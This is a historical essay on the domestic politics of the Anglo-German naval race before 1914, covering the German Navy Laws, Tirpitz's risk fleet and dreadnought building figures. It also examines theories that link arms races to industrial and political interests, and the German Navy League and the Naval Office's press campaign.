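# Navy leagues, shipbuilding firms and the domestic politics of naval races

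## The Anglo-German naval race and who had a stake in it at home

The Anglo-German naval race was a warship-building competition between the British and German empires in the years before the First World War. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dates it from Germany's first Navy Law to the collapse of the last serious talks on limiting the two fleets. Both sides measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battle cruisers. Britain had the world's largest navy throughout, and by 1914 Germany had the second largest. Bönker judges that the race did not cause the decision for war that year, but that it fed a hostility that left diplomats less room to negotiate.

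Governments ordered the ships, but many people outside government also wanted them built. In both countries, navy leagues (associations with paying members) campaigned for a larger fleet, newspapers gave naval news heavy coverage, and firms such as Krupp in Germany and Vickers in Britain sold the guns and armour. It is hard to say how much any of them mattered. The answer depends partly on who moved first and what each side already had on order.

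### Fixing a fleet by law

In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the German Naval Office (the Reichsmarineamt), the ministry that planned and bought the fleet. The next spring the Reichstag, the elected chamber of the German parliament, passed the first Navy Law. It fixed the navy at 19 battleships, 12 large cruisers and 30 small cruisers. Twelve of the battleships were already afloat or under construction. The law also set a replacement age for each type of ship, including 25 years for battleships and 20 for large cruisers. A second law in 1900 doubled the number of battleships to 38, and amendments followed in 1906, 1908 and 1912.

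The replacement ages did much to set the rate of building. A yearly budget buys only one year's ships, but a law that fixes the fleet at N ships and the life of each at L years commits the state to start an average of N/L new ships a year for as long as the law stands. After the 1906 amendment added six large cruisers, the legal fleet was 38 battleships with a 25-year life and 20 large cruisers with a 20-year life, or about 2.5 new capital ships a year. The 1908 amendment cut the battleships' life to 20 years, which raised the permanent rate to 2.9 without enlarging the fleet. The rate rose more sharply in the short run because a batch of old ships came due for replacement early.

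In the memorandum attached to the 1900 bill, the government gave a military and an industrial reason for fixing the shipbuilding programme by law. The military reason was that half-finished squadrons were of little use. The industrial reason was that private firms would invest in expensive works for building warships only if a statute guaranteed the whole programme, and without enough firms the navy would have to rely on a very few big suppliers. The state was therefore trying to draw firms into the business in 1900. The arms firms were not simply the cause of the programme, since some of the interests that later wanted more ships existed because of the Navy Laws.

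### What the fleet was for

Tirpitz had decided what kind of fleet he wanted before he took office. In a letter of February 1896, *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, he saw little hope in sending cruisers against British trade, because Germany had no ports abroad, Britain had ports and coal everywhere, and British warships would soon hunt the raiders down. The remaining option was a battle fleet concentrated in the North Sea.

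Bönker describes the target as two German capital ships for every three British, enough for a real fighting chance in a defensive war close to home. Tirpitz expected such a fleet to deter a British attack and to give Germany leverage, because a Britain that could no longer fight Germany without heavy losses would have to accept it as an equal empire. Germany did not need to be able to win. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915) reprints the core of the argument from the 1900 memorandum, which was that even a victorious enemy would lose so many ships against a strong German fleet that its own position in the world would no longer be safe. This danger to the enemy gave the "risk fleet" its name.

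In a draft memo of February 1900, which German History in Documents and Images prints as *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), officials in the Naval Office's budget department argued that Britain could not expand its fleet as fast as Germany. They calculated that the German battle fleet was one-third as strong as the British under the 1898 law and would be two-thirds as strong under the new bill. The British fleet was already so large that replacing its worn-out ships up to 1920 would take nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the 1898 law. Britain also had trouble finding sailors.

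The theory rested on guesses about British behaviour, which proved wrong fairly quickly. The 1900 memorandum assumed that a great naval power could not, as a rule, concentrate all its forces against Germany. In *England and the German Fleet*, a chapter of the memoirs he wrote to defend his record, Tirpitz (1920) complains that Lord Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, concentrated British naval power against Germany in 1904-05. The guess about building rates held until 1909.

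### The Dreadnought and the building race

Britain's older yardstick was the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to be at least equal to the next two navies combined. Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the Admiralty (the British naval ministry), told the House of Commons that the shipbuilding programme of 1889 would meet it by 1894, according to *British and Foreign Navies* in Hansard, the official record of debates. A speaker in a December 1893 debate in Hansard treated the standard as the accepted minimum, with France and Russia as the other two naval powers. Bönker finds that British planners noticed the German programme early but kept building mainly against other threats until well after 1906. By then Japan had destroyed Russia's sea power in the war of 1904-05 and Britain had settled its main quarrels with France, which left Germany as the remaining threat.

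In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship with a main armament entirely of big guns. The last German battleships of the old type carried four 11-inch guns each, and the first of the new type carried twelve, according to *Expansion and Organisation of the Imperial German Navy 1897-1918*. As the historian Sandhaus points out, the new ship made all earlier designs obsolete, and Britain's lead in older battleships lost most of its value. Germany could now compete on more equal terms, but it had to pay for much bigger ships and for widening the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea so that they could pass through.

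Tirpitz added dreadnoughts to his existing programme. Bönker puts the building rate at three large ships a year under the 1906 amendment and four a year for the next four years under the 1908 amendment. In his memoirs Tirpitz correctly insists that the 1908 amendment added no ships to the legal total, but he concedes that it sped up the building of dreadnoughts, which was what mattered in London.

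Hurd, a British naval writer whose wartime book is openly hostile to Germany, compiled the programmes year by year. His German figures match the ship-by-ship list in *Expansion and Organisation of the Imperial German Navy 1897-1918* up to 1912-13, so his bias does not seem to have distorted them.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905-06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906-07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907-08 | 3 | 3 |
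| 1908-09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909-10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910-11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911-12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912-13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913-14 | 5 | 3 |
| 1914-15 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 28 |

*Dreadnought-type capital ships, from Hurd. The German column leaves out the Blücher of 1906-07, a large cruiser with smaller guns. The British column leaves out three ships that came from Australia, New Zealand and the Federated Malay States.*

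Over the three programmes from 1906-07 to 1908-09, Germany laid down nine of these ships and Britain eight. In 1909, suspicions that Germany was building ships in secret set off a naval scare, a burst of public alarm about falling behind a rival, and the British government committed to eight in one year. Over the next four programmes, Britain laid down 19 and Germany 13. The Liberal government raised new taxes in the People's Budget and accepted a constitutional crisis to get them through. Germany had much more trouble raising new revenue, and a growing number of critics inside and outside its government wanted the money spent on the army.

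### The talks of 1912 and the position in 1914

Britain and Germany tried several times to reach an agreement, but failed. The best-known attempt came in February 1912, when Richard Burdon Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin. Tirpitz was then pressing for another amendment to Germany's navy law. In 1911 Germany had sent a gunboat to Morocco, then backed down after Britain warned that it would stand by France. By his own account, Tirpitz told the chancellor, the head of the German government, that this was a diplomatic defeat and that Germany needed the amendment to restore its prestige. The chancellor feared that the amendment would bring war with Britain.

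Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance. The British wanted to hold the competition at a low and affordable level while keeping a clear lead. Successive German chancellors wanted better relations, but Tirpitz had an effective veto and used it. Tirpitz recalls that he did all he could to keep the negotiations alive and that the British never took them seriously. His version is hard to accept in full, since he got his amendment. He gave up little as a result of the visit. He writes that the request fell from three extra ships to two, but the law of June 1912 raised the legal total by three, from 38 battleships to 41, and only left the building date of one of them open.

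By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships in service or under construction when war came, and Germany had 26. (Hurd's totals differ slightly, partly because he includes the 1914-15 programme.) Germany had about 58 per cent of Britain's total, only four ships short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted. But his theory failed, because Britain responded to the pressure by building more ships instead of making the concessions he had counted on. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany had lost the race, while the German navy's leaders struggled to admit it right up to 1914.

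### Who voted the money

In Britain the Admiralty submitted its budget for the coming year, the naval estimates, to the Commons. Hansard for December 1888 shows the routine, in which the House considered the estimates in committee and then received the resolutions. Ministers depended on a majority in the same House, so a revolt over the navy could in principle bring down a government. Parliament could also commit money for longer than a year. The financial resolution of 1889 in Hansard provided £21.5 million for shipbuilding, with £10 million coming from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, over seven years and the rest from ordinary votes over five. Britain had therefore fixed a naval programme years ahead before Germany did, but only for a limited period, whereas the German programme did not expire.

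The Reichstag had to approve every naval law and yearly budget, but it could not dismiss a minister. Tirpitz reported to the chancellor, took his orders from the Kaiser, and kept his post for almost nineteen years. The Navy Laws also limited the yearly vote, since a deputy who wanted to refuse a replacement ship had to go against a statute the Reichstag itself had passed. Under the 1898 law, shortening a ship's service life needed the Reichstag's consent, but lengthening it needed the consent of the Federal Council, the chamber of the German state governments. Deputies could therefore block a faster programme but could not slow one down on their own. In return, the laws of 1898 and 1900 barred the government from covering a naval shortfall with higher indirect taxes on goods that ordinary people consumed.

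This affected when campaigners could apply pressure at home. In Britain they had a new decision to influence every year, and ministers who could lose an election. German campaigners had only a few large decisions to influence, and between those, shipbuilding followed the schedule set by law whether or not anyone campaigned.

### The interests, and the question about them

The German Navy League was founded in 1898. By the end of 1911, according to Hurd, it had 298,000 individual members and another 756,000 who belonged through affiliated societies. The British league, founded in 1894-95, was older but had far fewer members. Both preached navalism, the belief that a nation's power and prosperity depend on a large battle fleet. Newspapers in both countries gave them an audience, as did the ministries, above all the German Naval Office, which set up a publicity section called the News Office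 in 1897.

The firms had the most obvious stake. Krupp and Vickers supplied armour and guns and also built ships. By 1912, six private German yards built warships on a significant scale. Three of them had apparently never sold one abroad, so their naval work depended entirely on the German programme. The political parties stood to gain votes. Tirpitz recalls that in the summer of 1907, before the Naval Office had decided on an amendment, the centrist parties and the Liberals were already competing over which would support it more strongly.

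Bönker attributes the build-up primarily to the decision-makers. The elites in each country considered its essentials non-negotiable, and pressure from the naval-industrial complexes (the lasting ties between a navy and its private suppliers) reinforced that view. This seems a reasonable starting point for judging whether the programmes would have been smaller, or ended sooner, without these interests, but it doesn't establish how many more ships were built because of that pressure.

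Lobbying and a real foreign threat can lead to many of the same events, which makes it hard to tell which was the cause. Before the 1912 amendment, German orders were about to fall from four capital ships a year to two under the 1908 schedule, so the shipyards and gun makers had a commercial reason to want a new bill. The Moroccan defeat gave Tirpitz a political reason at the same time. We can't tell from the bill itself which reason produced it. British building in 1909 is hard to explain for the same reason, since alarmed voters, shipbuilders short of work and an admiral sincerely worried about Germany would all have asked for more ships.

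Historians also disagree about the German threat. Those who study German policy stress how serious the challenge to Britain was, but Bönker notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany dominated British planning. If the naval historians are right, less of the British programme was a response to the German fleet. Lobbying would not necessarily explain the rest, because Britain also had an empire to defend against other powers.

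The two explanations predict different things in some cases. If lobbying matters, it should sometimes win ships that the naval ministry did not want, or keep orders coming after the danger has shrunk. Theories of arms races can help identify where to look for such cases. League records and the Naval Office's files can show who started a campaign and who paid for it, though seldom whether it changed a deputy's mind. Newspapers show what the public could read, and intelligence files show what ministers believed about the rival's yards when they placed their orders. Company accounts can establish that a firm profited from the race, but profit alone does not show that the firm caused it. Trials and public inquiries put some of the firms' dealings on the record, usually because an opponent had searched for them. Budgets, votes and election results come closest to measuring the effect of lobbying,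 since they show what legislators funded and how they fared in later elections.

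## Theories of how domestic interests sustain an arms race

Eckart Kehr published *Battleship Building and Party Politics in Germany, 1894-1901* in 1930, when German historians mostly explained a state's policy by the pressures it faced from abroad. According to *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982), Kehr argued that financial and political interests at home produced the fleet, and that Germany had not needed it to answer any foreign pressure. Most of his colleagues rejected the book. Historians rediscovered it in the 1960s, and much of the later work on domestic interests and arms races either builds on it or disputes its argument.

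### Ships in exchange for grain tariffs

Kehr described a bargain between heavy industry and the Junkers, the noble landowners of eastern Prussia. Heavy industry wanted steady orders for armour plate, guns and hulls. The Junkers saw little use in an expensive battle fleet that would enrich the industrialists, but they wanted to raise grain import duties, which trade treaties had lowered in the early 1890s. Neither group could get its way in the Reichstag alone, so the landowners' deputies voted for ships and the industrialists accepted higher food prices. The Catholic Centre party, whose votes were decisive, gained a leading position in parliament, and workers paid more for bread. On this account the deal caused foreign hostility, because the tariff angered Russia and the fleet angered Britain.

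The dates only loosely fit a bargain of navy votes for grain tariffs. The Reichstag passed the Navy Laws in 1898 and 1900 but did not raise the grain tariff until December 1902, so the landowners either voted for ships expecting a tariff later or had some other reason. They may also have wanted more than a tariff. *Agrarians versus Industrializers* treats their quarrel with industry as more than a dispute over duties. It places their campaign in a period of rapid social change, when the share of Germans living in places of 2,000 people or fewer fell from nearly two-thirds in 1875 to less than half by 1900. *Parties and interests in the 'marriage of iron and rye'*, which takes its title from the coalition's usual nickname, uses Reichstag votes to test rival accounts of the tariff side of the deal.

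Kehr's study also stops in 1901. Even if he is right about why Germany began building, that doesn't explain why it was still building dreadnoughts ten years later.

### The fleet as an answer to the Social Democrats

Volker Berghahn argued in *Der Tirpitz-Plan* (1971) that the naval programme continued because it served as a response to a domestic crisis. The crisis was the growth of the Social Democrats, the Marxist workers' party, whose vote rose at every Reichstag election from 1890 to 1912. A fleet gave other voters a national cause to rally around. Shipbuilding brought work, and success overseas would bring trade for the country and prestige for the Kaiser. A law that fixed the fleet's size years ahead would also loosen the Reichstag's hold on naval spending. Tirpitz had made part of this argument in a letter of December 1895, calling the economic gains from a great national task a strong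 palliative against Social Democracy.

If Berghahn is right, the programme was hard to stop because the government had staked the monarchy's reputation on it. Accepting a British limit would have looked like a defeat at home as well as abroad.

Hans-Ulrich Wehler used the term "social imperialism" for the general pattern in which a ruling group directs discontent at home towards success abroad to keep its position. Evans, in *Imperial Germany 1890-1914*, groups Wehler and Berghahn together as "Kehrites", but Berghahn differs from Kehr in an important way. In Weir's reading, Berghahn shows that Tirpitz built the fleet expressly to challenge Britain for mastery of the seas. The domestic benefits depended on that challenge succeeding, so evidence of a serious foreign aim doesn't count against Berghahn's theory, which also makes the theory difficult to test.

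The strategy failed, since the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, but its failure is weak evidence of the motive behind it. The motives of the people who campaigned for the fleet would be better evidence. Gustav Schmoller, an economist and social reformer, was a leading "navy professor", one of the academics who joined that campaign. Grimmer-Solem notes in *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair* that historians had not explored Schmoller's motives, although he seems an ideal candidate for testing the idea of social imperialism. The theory would be somewhat weaker if even a social reformer like Schmoller wanted the fleet for reasons unrelated to the Social Democrats.

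### Logrolling

The American political scientist Jack Snyder turned the German story into a general theory in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He argues that some groups have concentrated interests: each member gains a lot from a policy, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Such groups are easy to organise. If several of them share power, each can get what it most wants by tolerating what the others want, which political scientists call logrolling.

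A coalition of interest groups can produce a policy that nobody would have chosen. Suppose three groups each want a different programme. Each programme is worth 10 to the group that wants it, but costs each of the three groups 2 and everyone outside the coalition a total of 12. Each group would do best with only its own programme, for a gain of 8. With all three programmes it gains 4 (10 minus three times 2), but it gains nothing if the coalition breaks up. So all three go ahead, although each group thinks two of them are a waste. The coalition gains 12 in total and everybody else loses 36.

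In Snyder's account of Germany, the landowners got their tariff, the navy and heavy industry got the fleet, and the army got plans for a quick offensive war. Each policy alarmed at least one neighbour, and together they helped unite Russia, France and Britain against Germany, which none of the three groups had wanted.

The groups also needed to defend their expensive programmes as good for the whole nation. The "myths" in Snyder's title are the claims that helped them do this, such as that a rival will back down if threatened or that attacking is easier than defending. Over time the leaders may come to believe these claims, or their supporters may believe them too firmly for the leaders to retreat. Snyder can therefore explain why the policy outlasts the original deal.

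Snyder expects domestic interests to have done much less to sustain the arms race in Britain, because British industry had grown earlier and more gradually, which left economic interests less concentrated, and because the cabinet answered to a broad electorate. But Britain built far more dreadnoughts than Germany did. Either most of the British programme had causes outside Snyder's theory, such as the German fleet itself, or British interests were better organised than he allows.

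### Firms that create their own demand

Critics of the arms trade had made a simpler argument since before the war. In *Imperialism* (1902), the British economist J. A. Hobson argued that an aggressive foreign policy was bad business for the nation but profitable for a few trades, including shipbuilding and gun making. He gave investors the central role. Wages were too low, he argued, for people at home to buy all that industry could produce, so the rich invested their savings abroad and then wanted the state to protect those investments. In *The War of Steel and Gold* (1914), the journalist H. N. Brailsford wrote that the powers were competing mainly for loans, railways and concessions overseas, and that their fleets strengthened their diplomats' position in that competition. Both men treated arms firms as one part of a larger economic interest.

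Newbold's *How Europe Armed for War*, a socialist book of 1916, uses prewar trade papers and company reports to examine the firms themselves. His best example is Sir William Armstrong, who built a fast cruiser, the Esmeralda, for Chile. Armstrong then publicly announced that no British warship could catch her, escape from her or fight her successfully, and pointed out the danger to British trade. The Admiralty bought most of the guns and mountings for its own improved Esmeraldas from Armstrong's firm. He next built a better cruiser for Italy, and the cycle started again. At one point Argentina and Chile were arming against each other with cruisers that stood side by side in his yard.

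In the "merchants of death" thesis, named after a 1934 book by H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen, a firm sells a weapon abroad, warns its own government about that weapon, and then sells the government a means of countering it. This doesn't require the firm to lie. If the Esmeralda really was faster than anything in the British fleet, the Admiralty had a sound reason to respond, even though the firm selling the response had also built the Esmeralda. Newbold infers Armstrong's influence from the order of events and tells the story sarcastically, so his account is better evidence that this could happen than that it drove naval policy.

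The theory that arms firms sustain a race by selling to both sides also fits the Anglo-German case rather badly, because neither navy bought its dreadnoughts from the other country's yards. A British firm that wanted to profit from German building had to spread alarm about it through newspapers, members of parliament or the Admiralty, and such efforts are harder to trace than sales.

### McNeill's loop

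In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill describes how domestic interests can sustain an arms race without conspiring. He dates the process from 1884, when a naval scare in Britain led to extra money for warships. Weapons were changing quickly, and state arsenals and dockyards could not keep up. In *Battleships and Dividends*, Marchisio traces the resulting shift of work to private firms in both Britain and Italy.

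Private firms had to buy very expensive plant, much of it useless for anything but armaments, and they lost money when it stood idle. They therefore had a reason to design the next weapon before anyone asked for it. *Armstrongs and Vickers become armament firms* recounts that British firms drew up designs to interest the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, and to sell abroad. Officers who wanted the new weapon became the firm's allies inside the Admiralty. Politicians had shipyard workers among their voters. A new order then paid for more plant, and the firms needed further orders to keep it in use.

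There is good British evidence for the separate parts of this loop. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* reports that Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran ordnance at Vickers, complained that the firm had spent heavily on new works during the South African War of 1899-1902 and then received practically no further government orders. Officers also moved into the firms. Reginald Bacon, who had helped design HMS Dreadnought and then headed naval ordnance at the Admiralty, became managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, a gun maker, in 1909. Fisher, then First Sea Lord, complained to his minister that it was "very unpleasant our officers being seduced".

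McNeill's loop seems better at explaining why firms were ready to take advantage of the alarm about Germany than at explaining the alarm itself. According to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, the yearly value of naval orders for guns and munitions that went to private firms fell from £2.0 million in 1901-02 to £0.8 million in 1907-08, and stayed below £1 million until 1910-11. By 1913-14 it had reached £5.2 million. The firms had idle plant and well-connected directors throughout the years of low orders, so these were not enough to bring in more work. Something else must have changed around 1909, and fear of Germany is the obvious candidate.

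The connections may have mattered more for deciding which firms got the work. In 1906 the Admiralty wanted to keep its gun contracts with Armstrong's company and Vickers, the War Office wanted open competition, and the Treasury ruled that Coventry could bid. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis use the case to show that "the state" was several departments with different aims. They think Britain had a naval-industrial complex but conclude that it did not cause profiteering.

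Officers could also have a stake in a weapon without joining a firm. Weir draws on the historian Carl-Axel Gemzell, who thought that disputes over strategy divide officers into camps whose careers then depend on whether their side wins. Weir asks whether Tirpitz had become so identified with the battleship that he could not risk doubting it. If so, the Naval Office was itself an interest group.

### Nationalists from below

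Kehr and his followers thought that elites organised popular navalism. Geoff Eley challenged them in *Reshaping the Right* (1978), an article on the German Navy League, and at greater length in his book *Reshaping the German Right* (1980). He argued that many league activists were middle-class men whom the old local notables had kept out of politics, and that nationalism gave them a way to take part.

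In Eley's account, a government may encourage a navy league because it is useful. The members take the message seriously, and they don't have to balance a budget or placate foreign governments. They soon come to think the government is timid and attack it for building too few ships. Ministers then have to disown these supporters or give them some of what they want. The pressure can grow even if no firm pays for it and no official directs it. Checking whether the German league escaped government control in this way would require its own records and the Naval Office's files.

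British navalism may have developed in a similar way. Cesario (2016) finds that naval officers, journalists and, to a lesser extent, politicians deliberately built it up from 1884 onwards. The movement became more partisan and more radical after 1906, when a Liberal government had come to power and Fisher's reforms had divided the navy. Kehr's followers could be right about how a movement started, and Eley about how it later changed.

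### Explanations that begin abroad

Domestic interests may not be needed to explain an arms race. A battleship takes years to build, and a government can see a rival's ships more easily than its intentions. If it waits until those intentions are clear, it may be too late to catch up. Two governments that only want to be safe can therefore keep building against each other, and the influence of arms firms makes little difference. *Race with No Finish Line* similarly analyses the dreadnought race as a contest between great powers for regional dominance. This explanation is strongest for Britain, an island that depended on the sea. It explains Germany's decision to start less well, because Britain was not building against Germany in 1897. Its defenders can reply that Germany's trade was exposed to the British fleet whatever Britain intended at the time.

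A desire for status would also be enough to sustain a naval programme. Weir writes that a navy was then a sign of national greatness and virtually a requirement for worldwide influence. A government that cares about rank will want the ships that other great powers have, even if cheaper weapons would defend it better. Tirpitz's long neglect of the submarine fits this explanation well, but it also fits Gemzell's idea about careers, and it suited firms that had invested in armour plate.

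### Tests that could separate the theories

- **Did the lobbying come before or after the rival's move?** If a campaign begins before anything has changed in the rival's yards, and orders follow, domestic interests look like the cause. If the campaign follows a new foreign programme, it may only have amplified a response that was coming anyway. The relevant date is when people at home learned of the rival's plans, which could be well before a keel was laid or, if the rival was secretive, well after.
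- **Did the programme exceed what the naval staff asked for?** Extra ships that the admirals did not want would be strong evidence for Eley, or for firms with friends in parliament. The test works only in one direction. For McNeill and Berghahn the naval ministry is part of the domestic coalition, so a programme that matches its request exactly could still owe its size to domestic interests.
- **Did the firms get their way on price?** A firm that can create its own demand ought to be able to charge well for it. Weir finds that the Naval Office usually imposed its will on its suppliers, and that it made headway on price even against Krupp and Dillingen, which together held a monopoly on armour plate. This counts against the stronger versions of the "merchants of death" thesis. It does little damage to Kehr, whose industrialists could gain from steady orders at modest prices.
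- **Did spending fall when the lobby lost, or when the threat receded?** Ideally the two would happen at different times. In Germany the fixed schedule of the Navy Laws blurs the picture. The most useful moment may be 1912, when, by Weir's account, the Reichstag's budget priorities shifted back to the army. The British fleet was no less of a threat that year, so the security explanation has to appeal to growing danger on land from France and Russia. But an Army League also began campaigning in 1912, and the navy may simply have met a stronger lobby.

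## The German Navy League in its own records and the Naval Office's files

On 24 September 1900, three months after the Reichstag passed the second Navy Law, Frigate Captain August von Heeringen wrote a long internal memorandum about the News Office, the Naval Office's publicity section, which he ran. German History in Documents and Images has published an abridged translation as *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion* (1900). Heeringen wanted a bigger role for his department, so he had good reason to emphasize its successes. But he was writing for colleagues and also admitted several failures, and these admissions are more believable than his claims of success.

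### How the News Office worked

The office began work in the summer of 1897. That August the ambassador in Vienna, Philipp zu Eulenburg, warned his friend the Kaiser that Germans saw the coming naval bill as a way of satisfying an imperial "sport", and advised him to leave the public case to the experts. Rojek (2017), in *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*, quotes the Kaiser's cheerful reply. He would use his mouth only for eating, drinking and smoking. Tirpitz had meanwhile built a large bureau that fed naval material to between 1,000 and 1,500 newspapers and periodicals, partly through intermediaries. (This counts the papers that received the copy, and some may not have printed it.)

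Heeringen described sending short official items through Wolff's telegraph agency, and longer pieces that needed to look less official through news services that supplied many papers at once. He wanted articles of about a column and a half in a captivating style, and free photographs for the illustrated magazines. He had found professors most useful when someone from the office got to know them personally. He now hoped to recruit Catholic professors and the boards of associations, and to have the Kaiser honour some of them. The office also mailed its own literature to such people, so that they would absorb its views "without always being aware of it".

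Between campaigns the office compiled *Nauticus*, a yearbook on Germany's maritime interests. The office's slide lectures in the winter of 1899-1900 had been very well received. For schools Heeringen proposed wall maps, postcards and cheap illustrated booklets, and he hoped to persuade a popular children's author to write about the navy. He thought a sensational novel or play for adults would also help, but regretted that modern German history offered little suitable material.

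According to Rojek, naval officers also had to clear anything they wanted to publish about the navy with the News Office, because an open quarrel among experts could have confused the public and endangered the programme. Heeringen noted with satisfaction how quickly informed people, officers included, had accepted battleships as the core of the fleet. Some of them may have changed their minds, but his office was also stopping officers from disagreeing in print.

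The office agitated hardest before each of the first two Navy Laws, from the summer of 1897 to the spring of 1898 and from the autumn of 1899 to the spring of 1900. Heeringen already wanted the next campaign to promote expanding the fleet overseas, although Tirpitz still had to approve the theme. Six years later, the 1906 amendment added six large cruisers, mainly for overseas service. Heeringen meant to exploit foreign incidents when they occurred, but he didn't plan to wait for one. A domestic explanation predicts this order of events, with lobbying coming before any new move by the rival. In this case, though, a ministry was lobbying the public, and its own plans already took British sea power into account.

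### What had not worked

Heeringen conceded that the naval idea had not yet taken hold of the masses, though some of them had begun to think about it. He knew from experience that small newspapers took a long time to pick up an unfamiliar subject and influence their readers. Except for the *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, which the government used for official announcements, the large Berlin papers had hired their own naval specialists and sometimes refused the office's articles. He wanted to cultivate the provincial press instead, but so far the office had done little more than answer the papers that wrote in, usually once each.

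Heeringen also thought that opposition had grown among farmers and shrunk in commerce and industry. The best argument for the fleet was the growth of German industry and trade, but using it antagonized the agrarian camp, whose votes the government had always needed. If the office dropped the argument, it would lose the left-leaning, industry-minded people it was starting to win. He expected the coming fight over trade treaties to set the two camps against each other again, and predicted that industry would win, probably after a few decades.

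Heeringen's forecast of increasing bitterness between landowners and industrialists fits badly with Kehr's claim that ships were traded for grain tariffs. He would hardly have made it if he had known that the two groups had settled their differences. But he may not have known about a deal made above his rank, and he did expect the Reichstag to make concessions to the farmers for the time being, as it did with the tariff of 1902. The same memorandum gives modest support to Berghahn's theory. Heeringen believed that the naval movement could unite people in a way that would have been useful in an election, and he regretted that bills on meat inspection and public morals had divided the public at the same moment.

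His last worry was the Navy League. He wrote that it had "got off on the wrong foot from the beginning" and would hardly become popular, and he credited most of its achievements to his own office. He also feared that success would tempt the League to stop consulting him. The only remedy he could suggest was to keep in touch for as long as possible and rely on personal influence over its leaders. The League did become popular, and it also acted independently, as he had feared.

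### Krupp's friends and the Schweinburg affair

The League was founded in April 1898, a few weeks after the Reichstag passed the first Navy Law, so it can't have helped to win that vote. Diziol (2015), whose *Deutsche, werdet Mitglieder des Vaterlandes!* ("Germans, become members of the Fatherland!") is the fullest history of the League, identifies its founders as middlemen of Krupp and the Naval Office. Rojek, who draws on Diziol and on the historian Wilhelm Deist, explains that the founders wanted to pre-empt other naval associations that might form among the public and be harder to control. Heavy industry was strongly represented, and the Kaiser's brother, Prince Heinrich, became patron. Members were to spread the navy's message without anyone noticing that the News Office was behind it. Before each new bill, the League would give the impression that the whole country wanted more ships.

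The League's first secretary, Viktor Schweinburg, made this difficult. He was a journalist with close ties to Krupp and to heavy industry, so critics could easily present the League as a front for the armour makers. Several professors who supported the fleet kept their distance, and academics gave naval lectures through a separate body, the Free Association for Naval Lectures. Schweinburg was of Jewish origin, and some of the hostility was antisemitic. Diziol returns to him in a chapter on antisemitism in the League. Schweinburg resigned around the end of 1899, in the middle of the campaign for the second Navy Law. Krupp's people had wanted the League, but their visible involvement became a handicap to it, which is presumably part of what Heeringen meant by the wrong foot.

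After the 1900 law passed, the League's purpose was unclear. Some of its leaders wanted a mass membership, and according to Rojek, from 1902 they turned it into a decentralised, radical nationalist association that ran more and more of its own propaganda. Prince Otto zu Salm-Horstmar was president in these years, but August Keim, a retired general, was the driving force.

### Money, branches and what members did

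The records of the League's Berlin head office have disappeared. Hering (2015), in *Vorwort des Herausgebers*, the foreword to Diziol's book, describes what survives. The regional associations of Baden, Hamburg and Saxe-Weimar-Eisenach left files, as did the district association of Middle Franconia in northern Bavaria. Local branches left smaller collections, and the Hamburg political police kept papers on the League. Historians also have the League's journal, its annual reports, the minutes of its meetings, and the private papers of Keim, Tirpitz and two heads of the Krupp firm.

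The loss matters most for studying the League's finances. The League collected subscriptions and asked for gifts. The card in German History in Documents and Images' *German Navy League Postcard* (1902) shows Prince Heinrich and carries a handwritten request for a donation. According to the accompanying text, the government helped fund the League. Diziol's chapter on the League's finances mentions both Friedrich Alfred Krupp and his successor, Gustav. But without the head office's papers, historians have no central ledger from which to work out how much the League depended on Krupp or the state in any given year.

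Contemporary reports don't fill the gap. In April 1910 a cable from Berlin, the Press Association's *Total Membership*, put the League's funds at £1,679,190, after an increase of £219,940 in 1909. That is hard to believe, because it would have been nearly enough to buy a dreadnought. Someone may have printed marks as pounds. At about 20 marks to the pound, the League would have held a little over £80,000 and added about £11,000 in the year, which seems much more plausible for a large club funded mainly by small subscriptions.

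The League had local branches under regional associations, and Germans abroad ran branches as far away as Cape Town and Valparaíso. Members had a monthly journal, *Die Flotte* ("The Fleet"). Diziol devotes separate sections to the lectures and club evenings, the film shows, the trips to the coast, and the medals and badges. Farmers in particular apparently valued the medals and badges enormously. His discussion of the film shows includes Kattowitz, Leipzig and Dresden, all far from the sea.

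In June 1912, for example, Karl Ebert, a forty-year-old office manager at the electrical firm Siemens-Schuckert, travelled about ninety kilometres from Nuremberg to Weiltingen, a Franconian village of about a thousand people, to talk to the local branch in the village inn. According to Ebert's account, which Diziol quotes, the men asked about careers in the navy, relations with England, the prospects for a sea battle in the North Sea and the sinking of the *Titanic*. The pastor had brought notes so that he could question Ebert properly. They drank to everything connected with water and left after midnight. Ebert did not mention the latest amendment to the Navy Laws, which took effect that month, among the topics, though his list ends with "and so on".

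Hering thinks the League appealed to people partly because they could mix with their social superiors and feel that they belonged to a national elite. According to Diziol's summary, Eley found that most ordinary members took little active interest unless the League put on a show, such as a film or an outing to see the ships, and that a fairly small group of activists kept the movement going. Ebert's evening could support either view.

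### How many members?

By the eve of the war the League had about 330,000 individual members, roughly one German in two hundred. It had more than a million including members of affiliated bodies, such as veterans' associations that had joined as a group. Both figures are correct, but writers often give one without saying which it is. The introduction to Heeringen's memorandum in German History in Documents and Images gives the League "several hundred thousand members", while the text beside the postcard, from the same publisher, gives over a million.

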